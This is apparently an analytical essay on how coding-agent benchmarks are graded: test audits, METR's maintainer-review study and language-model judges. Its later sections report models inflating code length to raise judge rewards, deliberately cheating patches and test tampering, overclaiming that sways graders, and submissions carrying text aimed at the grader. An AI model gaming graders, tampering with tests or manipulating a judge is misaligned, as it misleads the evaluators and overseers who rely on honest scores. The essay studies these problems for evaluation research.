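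The alternative is to leave such details out of both the instructions and the tests. Datacurve took this approach in DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 projects in five programming languages. Its developers wrote every task, reference solution and grader specifically for the benchmark. The graders run the software and check behaviour that a user could observe, so an agent can name and organize internal functions in any way.

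*When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* (2026) describes how Datacurve reviews these graders. Reviewers check that each one accepts several ways of implementing the feature and rejects only faulty behaviour. Before a task is final, agents attempt it and a language model helps look for cases that the grader might misjudge. A person then fixes any problems. The grader is an ordinary program, so its verdicts don't depend on a language model's judgment.

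DeepSWE's prompts are less than half as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but its reference solutions average 668 lines across seven files. This makes the graders difficult to write, because an agent writing that much code can make more mistakes that the tests must catch, and short instructions leave it more legitimate choices that the tests must allow. Datacurve's own audit, which relied on a model judge, found very few wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected solutions.

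### Audits of DeepSWE

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran the benchmark's 113 reference solutions through their own graders a few days after its release. All of them failed at first because Kim's computer lacked a software component that the tests needed. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run alone. Kim didn't establish whether the tasks were faulty, the tests were unreliable or the environment had changed.

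Datacurve released a new version of DeepSWE in June 2026. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that Datacurve dealt with changes in outside software, removed unreliable tests and began grading each agent's submitted code in a clean environment. Overall pass rates and the order of the models stayed close to those of the first version. The faults were worth fixing, but they don't seem to have affected the published comparison much.

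*Veritas*, by Zhang and colleagues in a ByteDance-led team, reports a more demanding audit. They left out seven tasks whose reference solutions failed or gave unstable results in their environment. For each of the other 106, they removed one hunk (a block of neighbouring changes in a patch) at a time from the reference solution and ran the grader on what remained. In 36 tasks, at least one of these shortened patches still received full marks.

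Zhang and colleagues count these as defects because a patch with a missing piece is "incomplete by construction". But a patch can contain pieces that the task doesn't need, such as a comment, an extra safeguard or a tidier version of existing code. They don't report checking whether each removed hunk mattered, and their results for single lines suggest that some didn't. In 50 tasks, the patch still got full marks after they removed one line, and in at least 18 of these the line was only a comment or documentation.

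They did make such a check on Terminal-Bench, where they altered or cut short the reference solutions. The official tests accepted 44 altered results, and 34 of these met every requirement of the task. If the same proportion applied to DeepSWE, only about 8 of the 36 tasks would have a real gap. This estimate is only a reason for caution, because the alterations differed between the two benchmarks and removing a whole hunk may do more damage than removing one line.

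Some of the gaps could be important. In Datacurve's analysis, Claude models often overlooked part of a request that listed parallel requirements, such as supporting both synchronous and asynchronous use. If the missing hunk contained the code for asynchronous use, a grader that gave full marks would accept a mistake that agents make. If it contained only an explanation for other programmers, full marks would be justified.

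In the other 70 tasks, the grader caught every removal. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that those graders are thorough, because many removals stop the program from running, which almost any test would catch. A mutant that runs but gives a slightly wrong answer would be harder to catch. Even so, Zhang and colleagues call DeepSWE's official graders the strongest they examined.

### Using an existing standard

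Writers of behavioural tests still have to decide which behaviour is correct. Multi-step SWE, whose tasks ask an agent to keep extending its own code, takes that decision from material that existed before the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues give or cite this material in the instructions and, wherever possible, build the grader from it too:

- When an agent extends an interpreter for the programming language Lua from version 5.1 to 5.5, the grader runs Lua's official tests for each version.
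- When an agent builds a new database engine from its release notes, the grader can send the same queries to the established database program sqlite3 and compare the answers.
- When an agent moves an old web application to a newer framework, the grader replays recordings of how the original application behaved. It allows for any changes that the instructions mention.

The graders normally test the software only through its commands, network messages or files. A few also inspect the source code, but only to enforce rules in the instructions, such as a ban on an outdated function. Many steps give the agent some public tests to check its understanding, and the grader adds cases that the agent can't see. Experienced engineers check, in two rounds of review, that every graded behaviour is stated in the instructions or follows from the material.

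Stricter tests carry the least risk when the task is to make software faster without changing its output. In 16 of the benchmark's 18 optimization tasks, the output must match the original exactly. The grader can compare outputs on as many inputs as time allows, and each comparison enforces a requirement the agent knows about. These tasks also require a greater speedup than the reference solution achieved. Raising that threshold would make the tasks harder, but it wouldn't improve the check for correct output.

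A reference program is less reliable when a request has more than one correct output. A database may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one, so a grader that compares raw output with sqlite3's could reject a correct database for listing the same rows in a different order. The person who writes the grader has to know which differences matter, because the reference program's output doesn't show this.

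Mistakes of this kind would be costly in Multi-step SWE, because an agent solves a task only by passing every step.

### Where tests run out

Stricter tests work well for the shop's discount, a Lua interpreter or a faster encryption function, because someone can determine the right answer for untried inputs. Each new input then gives the grader another fair chance to catch a mistake. For an ordinary bug report, the right answer can be determined for only part of the behaviour. Tests can cover the crash that the user described and the features that must keep working, but further tests soon start to require specific behaviour where the user left the choice open.

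A request for a bakery website leaves most design choices open. Tests can confirm that the pages load, that the order form reaches the bakery and that the total equals the sum of the items. Yu, Cao and colleagues' own method requires a reference solution, but they suggest that testing general properties like these might work without one. Thousands of different websites can share a property, so a test for it doesn't force the agent to copy a particular site.

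Mutation testing offers little help with the rest. If a programmer changes the layout, colours or page order of a good bakery website, the result is usually another acceptable website, and a test that rejected it would repeat the mistake of the rounding test. A good grader should catch the changes that do make the site confusing or ugly, but to write a test for them, the programmer would first have to specify what makes a bakery website confusing or ugly.

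## Would maintainers accept the code that passes?

Open-source maintainers read each pull request, even if it passes the tests, and either merge it or ask for changes. They may object to confusing names, needless code, a departure from the project's habits or a bug that no test covers. In March 2026, METR published a study that used this kind of review to check SWE-bench Verified's automated grading.

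### How METR ran the study

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from pytest and one from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to look for false rejections. In the main analysis, METR counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected.

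METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people and some from AI, but not which. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR made two decisions that favoured the agents. It told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents for proper ones, and it deleted leftover debugging files.

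The maintainers also reviewed 47 randomly chosen reference solutions, which were patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%).

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

If maintainers turn down a third of the patches their own projects once merged, they would probably turn down some AI patches that deserve merging too. METR adjusts for this as follows:

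1. Take the share of a model's attempts that passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted. Suppose it is 34%.
2. Divide by the share of human patches they accepted: 34/68 gives 50%.
3. Divide the model's test score by the share of human patches that pass the tests. All of them do, so the test score stays the same.
4. Subtract the adjusted maintainer score from the test score.

Averaged over the five models, the adjusted maintainer score was 24.2 points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts, or about a third after the adjustment. Of the patches that passed, they accepted roughly 39%, or 58% after the adjustment. METR says that "roughly half" of passing patches would not be merged, though by this arithmetic the adjusted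 figure is a little over 40%.

The adjustment uses the correction formula for grader errors with *b* = 32% and *a* = 0. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI patches as often as human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the share of passing patches that deserve merging would be 51% instead of 58%.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would still leave a gap of about 15 to 29 points. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty, so the size of the gap is less certain than the standard error of 2.7 suggests.

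A larger worry is that the human patches were finished, while the AI patches were first attempts. OpenAI observes that pull requests in these projects often went through long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. Some maintainers may also have recognized a human patch because it was already in their project. So the 68% helps to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing, but it doesn't measure how often maintainers would accept a person's first draft.

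### Code that doesn't work and code that nobody wants

The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the issue or had bugs of its own, because it broke other code, or because of its quality, such as verbose code or a style the project doesn't use. Only the first two kinds of rejection suggest that the tests wrongly accepted the patch, because the tests weren't designed to check quality.

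METR's headline gap includes both functional faults and other objections. In mustaphah's (2026) forum discussion, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged*, one reader estimated from METR's chart that about a quarter of passing patches don't solve the problem. Other researchers using different methods found a similar share, 20% to 26%. The maintainers' figure could be too high if some of their functional objections were mistaken, since they had no working test setup to check them. Still, functional faults seem to explain only part of the gap.

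LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) quotes Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul, who notes that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code and regards many of the quality rejections as matters of opinion. That is fair for some of them. One of METR's published examples is a rejection over a comment in the code, which a forum reader found pedantic. But verbose code that ignores the project's existing functions makes more work for someone later, even if it passes every test.

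The reasons also differ between models. Claude Opus 4 got barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its attempts passed the tests and had only quality faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 passed almost as many tasks as Sonnet 4.5 (61 against 63) but wrote much weaker code by the maintainers' standards.

An evaluator can check some aspects of quality automatically. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) grades function with ordinary tests and maintainability with separate checks on the code's structure. Some attempts passed the tests but failed the structural checks. The hardest category was controlling dependencies between parts of a program. Only 2 of 46 attempts succeeded there, but the category contains just two tasks. Structural checks, like tests, can be unfairly strict.

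### The 2025 comparison

About seven months earlier, METR (2025) tried a smaller version of this. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each. The agent passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers, who weren't maintainers of either project, then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and found none that was ready to merge as it stood.

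Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. One had a fault in its core function, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which alone was enough to bring the acceptance rate to zero. In 2026, METR told maintainers to ignore this requirement.

One task was to write a function that slices text without cutting an emoji in half. The agent's version passed all the tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human one. But it included redundant input checks, duplicated something the library already had, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

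In another task, the agent wrote a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The agent's function returns the list, while the human version returns nothing. The tests don't check the return value, and the instructions leave it unclear. METR's reviewer noticed the difference but couldn't say which version was right, and passed the patch on functionality.

The zero acceptance rate is weak evidence because it is based on only four passing patches. It is consistent with a true acceptance rate as high as 60%, and METR cautioned readers against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The tasks were also much larger than those in the 2026 study. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

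METR's estimates of repair time may be more useful than the verdicts. It expected the four passing patches to take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks from scratch. These rough estimates suggest that a patch can be unacceptable as submitted and still save a developer time.

### Is acceptance rising more slowly than test scores?

In METR's main analysis, the adjusted maintainer score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. If this difference held up, test scores would exaggerate progress as well as ability. METR calls it weak evidence, and its further analyses show why. Standard errors are in brackets, and a negative number in the last column means that acceptance rose faster than test scores.

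| Analysis | Gap between tests and maintainers (points) | How much more slowly acceptance rose (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Adjusted, only models that led at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
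| Adjusted, pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but the slower rise appears only in some. Limiting the analysis to models that were the best available at release excludes only GPT-5, yet it shrinks the difference in trend to about a third of its standard error. The difference in trend reverses direction for scikit-learn. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so any apparent difference between those two projects might be due to their reviewers.

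Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further than METR, concluding from the maintainers' verdicts alone that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the verdicts: a steady rise, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. It tested each by fitting it to four of the five models and predicting the one left out. No change had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the steady rise.

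The re-analysis is a good reason to distrust METR's upward line, but a weak reason to believe in a flat one. The rising line typically missed by 11.4 points and the flat one by 10.0, which is a small difference for five models. With so few, leaving one out can change a slope a lot while hardly moving an average, so a flat line can predict better even if there is a real rise. GPT-5 also comes late in the series and scored badly on quality, which lowers the end of the line. Counting only acceptances also hides the kind of progress METR saw between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, where faults became milder without disappearing.

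METR also converted the verdicts into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. For GPT-5, the horizons were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to estimate these horizons precisely, and METR considers only the large difference between the test-based and maintainer-based horizons reliable.

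### One attempt without feedback

Each model had one attempt, in one harness, and never saw the reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR expects better prompting to remove many of the quality problems, since models can often follow a convention once somebody points it out. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests succeed when the agents respond to reviewers' requests and converge on what the reviewers want. An evaluation with two or three rounds of review could therefore produce a much smaller gap.

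The reviews weren't entirely realistic either. Because METR restored old versions of the projects, the maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests, which may have made them less suspicious of bugs. The maintainers also judged patches for old issues by present standards. They saw the same issue several times with different patches, although METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

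The study's most important limitation now is the age of its models. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) reports that AI-written fixes for one terminal library went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. About 80% of the pull requests de Icaza receives now involve AI. This is one maintainer's impression, but it is enough to make the 24.2-point gap a poor estimate for current models. The gap could have shrunk as the code improved, or grown if training on test results raised test scores faster than other aspects of code quality.

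### How good a standard is a maintainer?

Reviewers disagreed about patches long before coding agents existed. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) describes a patch to the Qt software project that one reviewer approved with the highest score (+2) and another blocked with the lowest (−2), because they disagreed about how much the patch should cover. The two reviewers argued for five days without agreeing. A month later the contributor gave up on the patch and never submitted another to that project. Even a very careful grader could not have determined a "correct" verdict for this patch.

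Reviewers also respond to who wrote the code. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed the automatic checks. For refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. The true effect of authorship is probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and its wording differed slightly. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers gave no reason for most of the pull requests they flagged as "AI slop". The reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me".

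Maintainers might be harsher on code they think a model wrote. METR hid the source of each patch to prevent this, but reviewers could sometimes guess it from the style, and one complained of a "useless AI slop comment". Dividing by the human acceptance rate would not correct for any such bias.

Maintainers' standards also change over time. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects, along with 228 in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. A maintainer might therefore accept a patch now that they would have sent back two years ago, and a benchmark based on new reviews would count this as model progress.

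More permissive reviews let more faults through. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests written by agents and 5,044 written by humans in the same projects. The odds that a later change had to fix the merged code were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. A merge therefore doesn't prove that code is correct.

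Barnett's study also suggests that people answer narrower questions more consistently. Annotators had to decide whether a later change really fixed the earlier one, a much narrower question than whether to merge a patch, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An evaluator who wants to know whether the tests were wrong could likewise ask reviewers only whether the patch does what the issue requires, have them demonstrate any failure with an input, and collect their views on quality separately. OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro shows that people and agents can disagree even on narrow questions, but others can check a failing input.

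Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. If each reviewer independently rejects 32% of good patches, a majority vote of three would still reject 24%. If all three share the same local preferences, voting wouldn't lower the 32% rate at all.

Reviewing each patch three times would also triple the cost. METR (2026) paid developers $150 an hour in one study of AI tools and $50 in the next, and thinks the lower rate affected who took part. At those rates, three 15-minute reviews of one patch for each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks would cost between about $19,000 and $56,000, and the evaluator would have to pay again for every new model. It would be cheaper to have maintainers write down their criteria once and then reuse those criteria. *FrontierCode* (Hyrax, 2026) describes a benchmark for which Cognition did this with more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects.

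## Can a language model grade open-ended software?

Once maintainers have written down their criteria, benchmark builders increasingly use a language model to check each submission against them. The model can assess qualities that tests miss, such as whether customers can find the order form on a bakery's website. It can also make mistakes, and how much they matter depends on the evidence the model receives and how the benchmark turns its verdicts into a score.

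### Three designs

The simplest judge grades source code and screenshots of the finished product against a rubric. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, describes one for websites, with rubrics that average 25.9 items per task. About 38% of the items concern function, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The rubrics also helped human reviewers agree with one another, for example by making them less likely to prefer a site that looked impressive but didn't work.

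A screenshot of the bakery's order form shows a button, but not what happens when a customer clicks it. A static judge like this one has to infer that from the code, and it can't see menus or messages that appear only after a click. The Qwen Team therefore built an interactive judge, which uses the website:

1. Software opens the page and extracts its structure, the state of the browser and the keys that the page responds to. It also prepares a list of critical criteria and a list of detailed ones.
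2. A planning model writes the complete list of actions in one go, such as scrolling to the form, entering two loaves and clicking "Order".
3. A server carries out the actions in a live browser. It records the screen, changes to the page and any messages the browser logs.
4. A judge model scores the website against the criteria, using frames from the recording together with the source code.

The planner chooses all the clicks before any are made. The Qwen Team decided against a judge that chooses each click after seeing the result of the last, because it would cost more and its errors would build up from step to step. But a fixed plan can't adapt. If the bakery's site opens with an unexpected pop-up, the remaining clicks may miss their targets, and a working order form could look broken.

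An agentic judge can adapt, because it works much like the coding agent it grades. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Surge AI. When the coding agent finishes, a program saves its transcript and changes. For 44 of the benchmark's 60 tasks, the program also runs automatic checks, usually the project's own tests. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, then reads the transcript, inspects the code and runs it. In 17 tasks it can also open the application in a browser. It has notes from the task's author on relevant facts about the project, with file and line references. For each criterion, it returns a pass, partial or fail and cites its evidence.

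Test results are only part of that evidence, and an attempt can't pass or fail on them alone. In one task, a user of a charitable-giving app asks for a way to split donations between several organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure for this, and all 267 of its tests passed, as did four browser tests. But the app could already split donations, and the agent had come across the code that did it. A grader that only ran tests would have accepted the work and left the company with two systems for the same job. Under the rubric, the grader also checks whether the agent pointed out the existing feature.

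### The sudo L7 pass rule

Senior engineers wrote each of the 60 tasks around a point where a frontier model had failed, and 38 of the tasks use private production code. The requests are as vague as real ones can be, such as "Make this faster". The agent never sees the rubric, which has a median of 22 criteria per task and 1,287 in total.

Of these criteria, 374 are gating. An attempt passes only if the grader gives it a full pass, not a partial, on every gating criterion for the task. The other criteria can't block a pass. The grader doesn't know which criteria are gating, so it can't adjust its verdicts to make an attempt pass or fail. Of the gating criteria, 54% have no functional-correctness tag. These cover, for example, whether the agent checked its work, warned about a risk or described its results truthfully.

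Heiner and colleagues keep the real criteria secret, but they wrote a sample criterion. In the sample, a user wants the software to reply "received" to incoming messages that it failed to process, so that business partners stop resending them. This could lose the messages permanently. The criterion accepts any design that keeps them, such as saving each message before replying or retrying internally. It also accepts an agent that does exactly what the user asked and warns about the loss. It would be hard to write a fixed test suite that accepts all of these answers.

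On the November 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 46.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra passed between 31% and 34%, and none of the other 13 models passed more than 18.9%. With only 60 tasks, the differences among the top three could be due to chance.

### What 85% agreement means

Heiner and colleagues compared three models with software engineers to test whether a model could apply the rubrics. The published results cover 293 verdicts on single criteria, from five tasks that two engineers labelled. Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the first engineer on 85% of the verdicts, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each agreed on 86%. The second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. By this measure, a model could replace the second engineer without reducing agreement.

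GPT-6 Sol, which produced the leaderboard's verdicts, was not one of the three. Surge AI chose it after an internal comparison rated it equal to frontier graders and much cheaper, but the paper gives no agreement figure for it.

The labelling method may also have raised every figure, including the engineers' agreement with each other. When the three models gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before they confirmed or overturned it. Suppose the models were unanimous on 75% of the verdicts and the engineers confirmed 95% of those. An overall agreement of 85% would then mean only 55% agreement where the models disagreed, which is close to chance. The paper doesn't report those verdicts separately. Raw percentages can also look high simply because most criteria have the same answer.

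To pass a task, an attempt must meet every gating criterion, and an average task has about six. Even if the 85% figure is accurate, a grader that judged each criterion correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a flawless attempt only 38% of the time (0.85⁶).

| Correct verdicts on each criterion | Flawless attempt passes | Attempt with one gating miss passes |
|---|---|---|
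| 85% | 38% | 7% |
| 92% | 61% | 5% |
| 98% | 89% | 2% |

The first row can't be right for this leaderboard, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above 38%. One reason is that when the model and an engineer disagree, the engineer may be the one who is wrong. If both err independently and equally often, a 15% disagreement rate means each is wrong about 8% of the time. This error rate corresponds to the second row, where a reported 52.2% would mean a true success rate of about 85%. In the third row, it would mean about 58%.

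These figures assume that mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions. Mistakes probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, which would mean fewer attempts get a wrong overall verdict. Gating criteria may also be easier to judge than the rest. If the grader is mostly too lenient, the true success rate could be below 52.2%. The published agreement rate is therefore compatible with very different true success rates, and an evaluator would need human verdicts on whole attempts to tell which is right.

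The study has a little evidence of that kind, from 15 pairs of attempts at the same task for which the engineers and models also indicated the better attempt. The second engineer and Gemini 4 Argon each agreed with the first engineer on 14 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13, and GPT-6 Astra on only 9. GPT-6 Astra had matched the engineer on 86% of criteria, so agreement on criteria doesn't guarantee agreement on which attempt is better. But 15 pairs are too few to show that GPT-6 Astra is a worse grader than the other two models.

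### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

The Qwen Team tested its static judge on 671 web tasks completed by eight models. The rank correlation between the judge's order of the models and people's order was 0.905 with Qwen3.6-Max as the judge and 0.810 with Qwen3.7-Plus. If no models tied, a second correlation measure implies that Qwen3.6-Max put 25 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the same order as people did, and Qwen3.7-Plus put 24.

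The judges did much worse on 15,698 comparisons between individual websites. Qwen3.7-Plus agreed with people on 40% to 41% of them, and Qwen3.6-Max on 34% to 36%. Choosing the better website by coin toss would agree with people half the time, so both judges appear to be worse than chance.

Ties probably explain much of this. The table of results gives no rule for them, but if either the people or the judge can call a tie, there are three possible outcomes, and the 50% baseline no longer applies. Suppose the judge gives both websites the same score in 40% of comparisons, and each tie counts as a disagreement. An overall agreement of 40% would then mean the judge agreed with people in two thirds of the rest.

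One result suggests this happened. A stricter prompt spread the judge's scores further apart, which should produce fewer ties, and it raised agreement on single comparisons by one or two points without changing the ranking. The low figures therefore don't show that the judge usually scores the worse website higher, but its verdict on any one pair is still a poor substitute for a person's.

A judge can still rank models well because its random mistakes average out over many tasks. Suppose model A makes a better website than model B on 70% of tasks, and the judge recognizes the better website only 60% of the time. On average, the judge will prefer A's website on 54% of tasks, because 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Over 671 tasks, it will rank A above B about 98% of the time.

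Mistakes that favour one model don't average out. Suppose A's website is better on 70% of tasks, but B writes longer code and the judge scores longer code higher. The judge now picks A's website on only 50% of the tasks where it is better, and B's on 70% of the tasks where it is better. It is right on 56% of all tasks, only slightly less often than before, but it prefers A on just 44% of them. It therefore ranks B above A, and adding more tasks would only make that wrong ranking look more certain.

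Static judges can overrate long programs. When the Qwen Team used them to supply rewards during training, models learned to write increasing amounts of styling code and JavaScript, which raised their scores. A long enough program may contain something that resembles each of the 26 features a judge checks for. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the models scored higher on test tasks. Extra code doesn't raise the score there unless it changes what happens in the browser, though this protection is incomplete because the interactive judge also receives the source code.

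Training also depends more on single verdicts than a leaderboard does. In another experiment, the team had a model make four websites for each request, used the interactive judge to select from them, and trained the model further on the selection. The model's score on a benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84. This suggests that the judge's verdicts on single websites are informative, though some of the gain may have come from the extra training itself.

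### Who writes the criteria, and who checks the judge?

Other benchmarks give the model judge a larger or smaller role:

| Benchmark | Who writes the criteria | What blocks a pass | What the model judges | Check of the judge against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo L7 | Senior engineers | Any missed gating criterion | Everything | Three other models, on five tasks |
| FrontierCode | Project maintainers | Any missed blocker | Code quality and parts of scope | No agreement rate published with version 1 |
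| SWE-Together | A language model | A score below 0.85 | Everything | None reported in the main text |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Engineers who know the code | A failed gate gives zero, a failed blocker caps the score | 0.85% of the total weight | None reported, only plans for an audit by an independent judge |

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks, on each of which maintainers spent more than 40 hours. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code. These tests must fail there, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the problem. A language model decides whether the code fits the project's style and whether some of the changes stayed within the right part of a file.

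FrontierCode also uses a model to prevent false rejections. If a correct patch fails because it uses a different function name from the tests, the model edits the tests or the patch to match, and the tests then determine whether the patch passes. This solves a problem that invalidated many SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but a careless edit could hide a bug in the patch, so the edits need checking too.

A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, even if it works. In one task, the agent has to write a function for warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text, so no test of the program's current behaviour could detect the problem. But a maintainer had made consistent use of the function a blocker, because a later change could send the lines to different places.

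The task authors tested their rubrics by trying to pass with bad solutions, as a lazy programmer might. They also wrote unusual but valid solutions, which had to pass, and four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out. These are good checks of each rubric, but they don't measure how often the judge agrees with a maintainer about real agents' work. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement in accuracy, which they describe in one place as a lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's and in another as fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't check either version because the tasks are private. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

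Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria, with more emphasis on thoroughness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, while Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had used the previous version to present the model as close to the frontier. The company has an obvious interest in the results, but the new version put its own model further behind. It isn't clear whether the wider gap comes from better criteria, since the tasks changed too.

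A thorough solution meets requirements that nobody stated, but unstated requirements also made many hidden tests unfair. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets the standard that a task may depend on an unwritten convention if the agent can discover it in the project, but not on a fact that appears nowhere in the project. By this standard, a rubric can fairly expect an agent to notice an existing donation feature but not to guess an arbitrary function name.

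ExpertCrowd-SWE relies on model judgment far less than the others. Vrdoljak and colleagues, engineers from the freelance network Toptal, wrote 100 tasks with weighted criteria, almost all of which are programs that check behaviour. Only ten tasks have any model-judged criteria, because the team worried about bias and reliability. Failing a gate, for example by tampering with the project's tests, gives a score of zero. Failing a blocker caps the score, for example at 0.60. Every grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged project none. Nearly half of the tasks also have patches deliberately written to be good, lazy or cheating, which the grader must classify correctly.

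Partial credit helps separate the models. Four of the seven earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so an all-or-nothing rule would barely distinguish them, but their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. Executable criteria suit only some requests, though. They can check a database's answers more easily than whether an agent should have questioned the request.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 109 tasks made from recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents. During the test, a model plays the user and sends follow-up requests. A model also writes a rubric of weighted goals before it sees any of the submissions it will grade. It then decides whether the final code meets each goal, and a submission passes if the goals it meets carry at least 85% of the weight.

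Fixing the rubric in advance prevents the judge from inventing criteria to suit a submission, but the criteria can still be wrong. Of 93 reference patches, only 73 (78%) passed. About 35% of the goals they missed concerned the process, such as finding the cause before editing or explaining the change to the user, which a patch can't show. Wu and colleagues argue that these goals penalize every submission alike, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the scores. The highest score was Claude Opus 4.8's 63%. Four people mostly couldn't tell the simulated user from a real one, but that test didn't measure the accuracy of the judge's verdicts on code.

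### Does a judge favour its own family?

Earlier research found that language models can favour their own text. This is a concern for sudo L7, where an OpenAI model grades two others from OpenAI. Heiner and colleagues argue that favouritism can't have decided the top of the leaderboard, because both of those models rank below the top three Claude models.

This is a good answer for first place, but the other rankings are less certain. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 12 to 15 points ahead of the best model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic, and favouritism could account for some of that gap. It could also explain why Claude Fable 5.1 ranks between them instead of above both. Claude's lead over the OpenAI models might be larger with a neutral grader.

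A direct test of family bias would be to have judges from several companies grade the same attempts. *Benchmark Factory* did this on simpler tasks with one judge from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and both gave the same ranking. This suggests that rankings may hold up across judges, but family bias might be stronger when the rubric leaves more to the judge. Surge AI saved its verdicts with their evidence, so it could regrade a sample with a Claude or Gemini model and see which gaps change.

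### Persuasive submissions and shared mistakes

A submission can influence a judge without improving the software, for example through longer code or a confident tone. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cite studies in which assertive answers seemed more factual to people than they were, and in which training on human feedback increased models' persuasiveness more than their correctness. A submission can also contain text that looks like instructions to the grader, which sudo L7 marks as untrusted.

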